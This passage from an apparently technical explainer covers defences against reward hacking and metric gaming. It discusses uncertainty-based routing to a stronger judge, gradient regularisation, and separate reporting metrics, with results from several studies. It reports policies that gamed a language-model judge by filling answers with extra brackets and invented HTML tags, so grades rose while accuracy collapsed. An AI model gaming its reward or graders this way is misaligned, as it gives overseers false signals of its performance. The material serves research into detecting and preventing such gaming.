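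The ratings first need a common scale. Xu, Lu and colleagues point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) that two reward models can give very different ratings and still rank answers identically, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the ranking. Subtracting each model's average rating for the prompt removes this false disagreement.

Known cases of shared errors include the following:

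| Measures | What they share |
|---|---|
| PESQ and the composite scores COVL, CBAK and CSIG | PESQ's flaws, since PESQ dominates CBAK (69% of its variation) and CSIG (59%) as well as COVL |
| CometKiwi, COMET-22, XCOMET, MetricX and Remedy | Rising ratings for faulty Icelandic translations |
| The safety judges Jev and Llama-Guard-3 | Many of the harmful responses that they miss |

In the Icelandic case, from Tan and colleagues, the generators were weak in Icelandic and often mixed in words from other languages, such as Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, CometKiwi chose translations that all four neural metrics rated higher, but BLEU and ChrF++ (a variant of ChrF) fell sharply for every generator except the largest. The neural metrics were wrong, and the drop in the simpler word-matching scores correctly indicated a problem.

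On English–Japanese, the word-matching metrics were the misleading ones. Raters scored the 7-billion-parameter generator with 1,024 candidates at 67.4, about the same as a 32-billion-parameter generator with one candidate (67.1), although the larger generator had higher BLEU and ChrF++ scores. Either kind of metric can be wrong, so when dissimilar metrics disagree, somebody has to read the outputs.

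### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A cheap scorer can handle the easy cases and leave the others to an expensive judge. Xu and colleagues built such a system from an 8-billion-parameter reward model and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The reward model learned from 6,766 pairs of answers that people had compared. For each new pair it predicts which answer is better and computes an uncertainty

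$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features of the pair, $\lambda$ is a scaling constant, and $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training data cover well. A pair unlike the training data therefore has a high $u$. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides instead. This measure deliberately leaves out the uncertainty that arises when two answers are about equally good, since a stronger judge can't do much about that.

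On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, accuracy depended on how many pairs went to the judge and how the system chose them:

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending 9.2% of the pairs to the judge brought 38% of the possible gain and took 245 seconds, compared with 1,113 for sending all of them. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, sending 10.7% raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.6%. This was only 18% of the possible gain, because the judge alone scored 88.1%. The reward model makes many more mistakes on RM-Bench, and most of them are in pairs below the threshold.

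The benefit in reinforcement learning was small. On Arena-Hard, the trained policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.9% with 9.0% of pairs sent to it, and 29.8% with 18.3%. When a similar number of pairs was chosen at random, the win rates were 27.7% and 28.5%. No run used the judge for every pair, so the best achievable result is unknown.

Routing corrects the scorer's errors only on outputs it flags as uncertain, and the judge's own errors remain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why good flagging is hard. Training on the target distribution with a suitable loss, such as cross-entropy, automatically gives well-calibrated uncertainty. Judges built from general-purpose language models lack this guarantee, and the uncertainty such models report is unreliable. Reinforcement learning could worsen the problem by favouring outputs that the scorer confidently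 overrates, since those never reach the judge.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the reward. A wrong answer with one peculiar arrangement of brackets might get full marks from a judge, while the same answer with slightly different formatting gets none. A real improvement should survive small changes. They therefore penalise steepness, and training maximises

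$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward, as before, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but near the top it is larger when the peak curves more sharply. At the same distance from the top, a peak with ten times the curvature has ten times the gradient and a hundred times the penalty. Training with the penalty therefore tends to settle on broad peaks.

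Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would require second derivatives. The method avoids this by computing the ordinary gradient twice, first at the current parameters and then after a small step $\varepsilon$ along that gradient:

$$\nabla \lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2 \approx \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\nabla J\big(\theta + \varepsilon \nabla J(\theta)\big) - \nabla J(\theta)\Big)$$

Both computations use the same sampled outputs. In one mathematics experiment, generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.06 seconds without the penalty and 0.15 with it, so the penalty made the whole step about 1% longer.

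The main test of gaming used GSM8K again, but with a language-model judge in place of the checking program. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and graded correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives the policy's true accuracy after training:

| Training | Policy with 0.5 billion parameters | Policy with 1.5 billion parameters |
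|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Checking program, no regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without regularisation, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The judge's grades rose while accuracy fell, and the researchers found policies filling their answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge was given the correct answer, so missing information doesn't explain its mistakes. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty for both policies, but neither policy did as well as it did with the checking program, so the judge's errors still hurt performance. The results for the smaller policy are averages of three runs.

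In the smaller policy's unregularised run, the gradient's size also rose when the exploitation began. A developer could use this rise as an easy warning sign, but Ackermann and colleagues caution that the gradient could stay small despite exploitation. This could happen if the reward has a broad peak at bad outputs and regularisation steers the policy towards it. They saw no such case in their experiments. A judge that gives a little more credit for every extra sentence might be one, since its rating changes gradually with length. Their theory also assumes continuous outputs and a true reward that changes smoothly, which is doubtful for arithmetic, where one digit can make an answer wrong.

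A related method keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the original generator in it with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues found that long training between these resets also leads to flatter regions. On summaries, the resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by the reward model that supplied the training preferences. One of the four models they tried did not improve, and the method needs many more training steps.

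### Keeping the reporting metric separate

Developers should not report success using the same metric they used for training or selection. Tan and colleagues follow this rule by using CometKiwi only to choose translations. Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues breaks it, because GPT-4.1-nano both supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged the finished policies. The largest policy won 59.2% of comparisons with gradient regularisation and 52.8% with a KL penalty. The higher win rate is evidence of less scorer error, but it can't reveal flaws in GPT-4.1-nano's own judgement.

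Pombal and colleagues object that switching to another metric is often not enough. Most neural translation metrics learn from similar data with similar designs, so a gain from exploiting one can show up in the others. In their English–Chinese test, choosing translations by COMET-22 changed the scores as follows:

| Metric | Ordinary decoding | Chosen by COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 87.22 | 88.38 |
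| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 |
| XCOMET, with a reference | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| ChrF | 43.23 | 39.75 |

A developer who reported only CometKiwi and XCOMET would have followed the rule and found what looked like independent confirmation. Pombal and colleagues conclude that a related metric may be just as misleading as the one used for selection. Tan and colleagues' results may have the same problem, because XCOMET comes from the same family as CometKiwi. The 7-billion-parameter generator made 39% of its total gain on XCOMET between 8 and 1,024 candidates, but only 17% of its total gain on Remedy. Part of the XCOMET gain may therefore be an artefact, although the two metrics may simply respond differently to the same improvement.

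The reporting metric should therefore differ from the selection metric in what it measures and in its training data. As in the test plan, a fall in the reporting metric's score is a warning that human ratings are needed.

A developer using these safeguards has to choose the stopping point, the blending weight, the routing threshold and the strength of each penalty, and any measure used to make those choices becomes a selection metric too. Suppose 20 saved versions of a generator are equally good and their measured scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest measured score will then be about 0.9 points too high on average. The developer therefore needs one measure for tuning and a different one, preferably human ratings on new inputs, that stays unused until all the choices are final.
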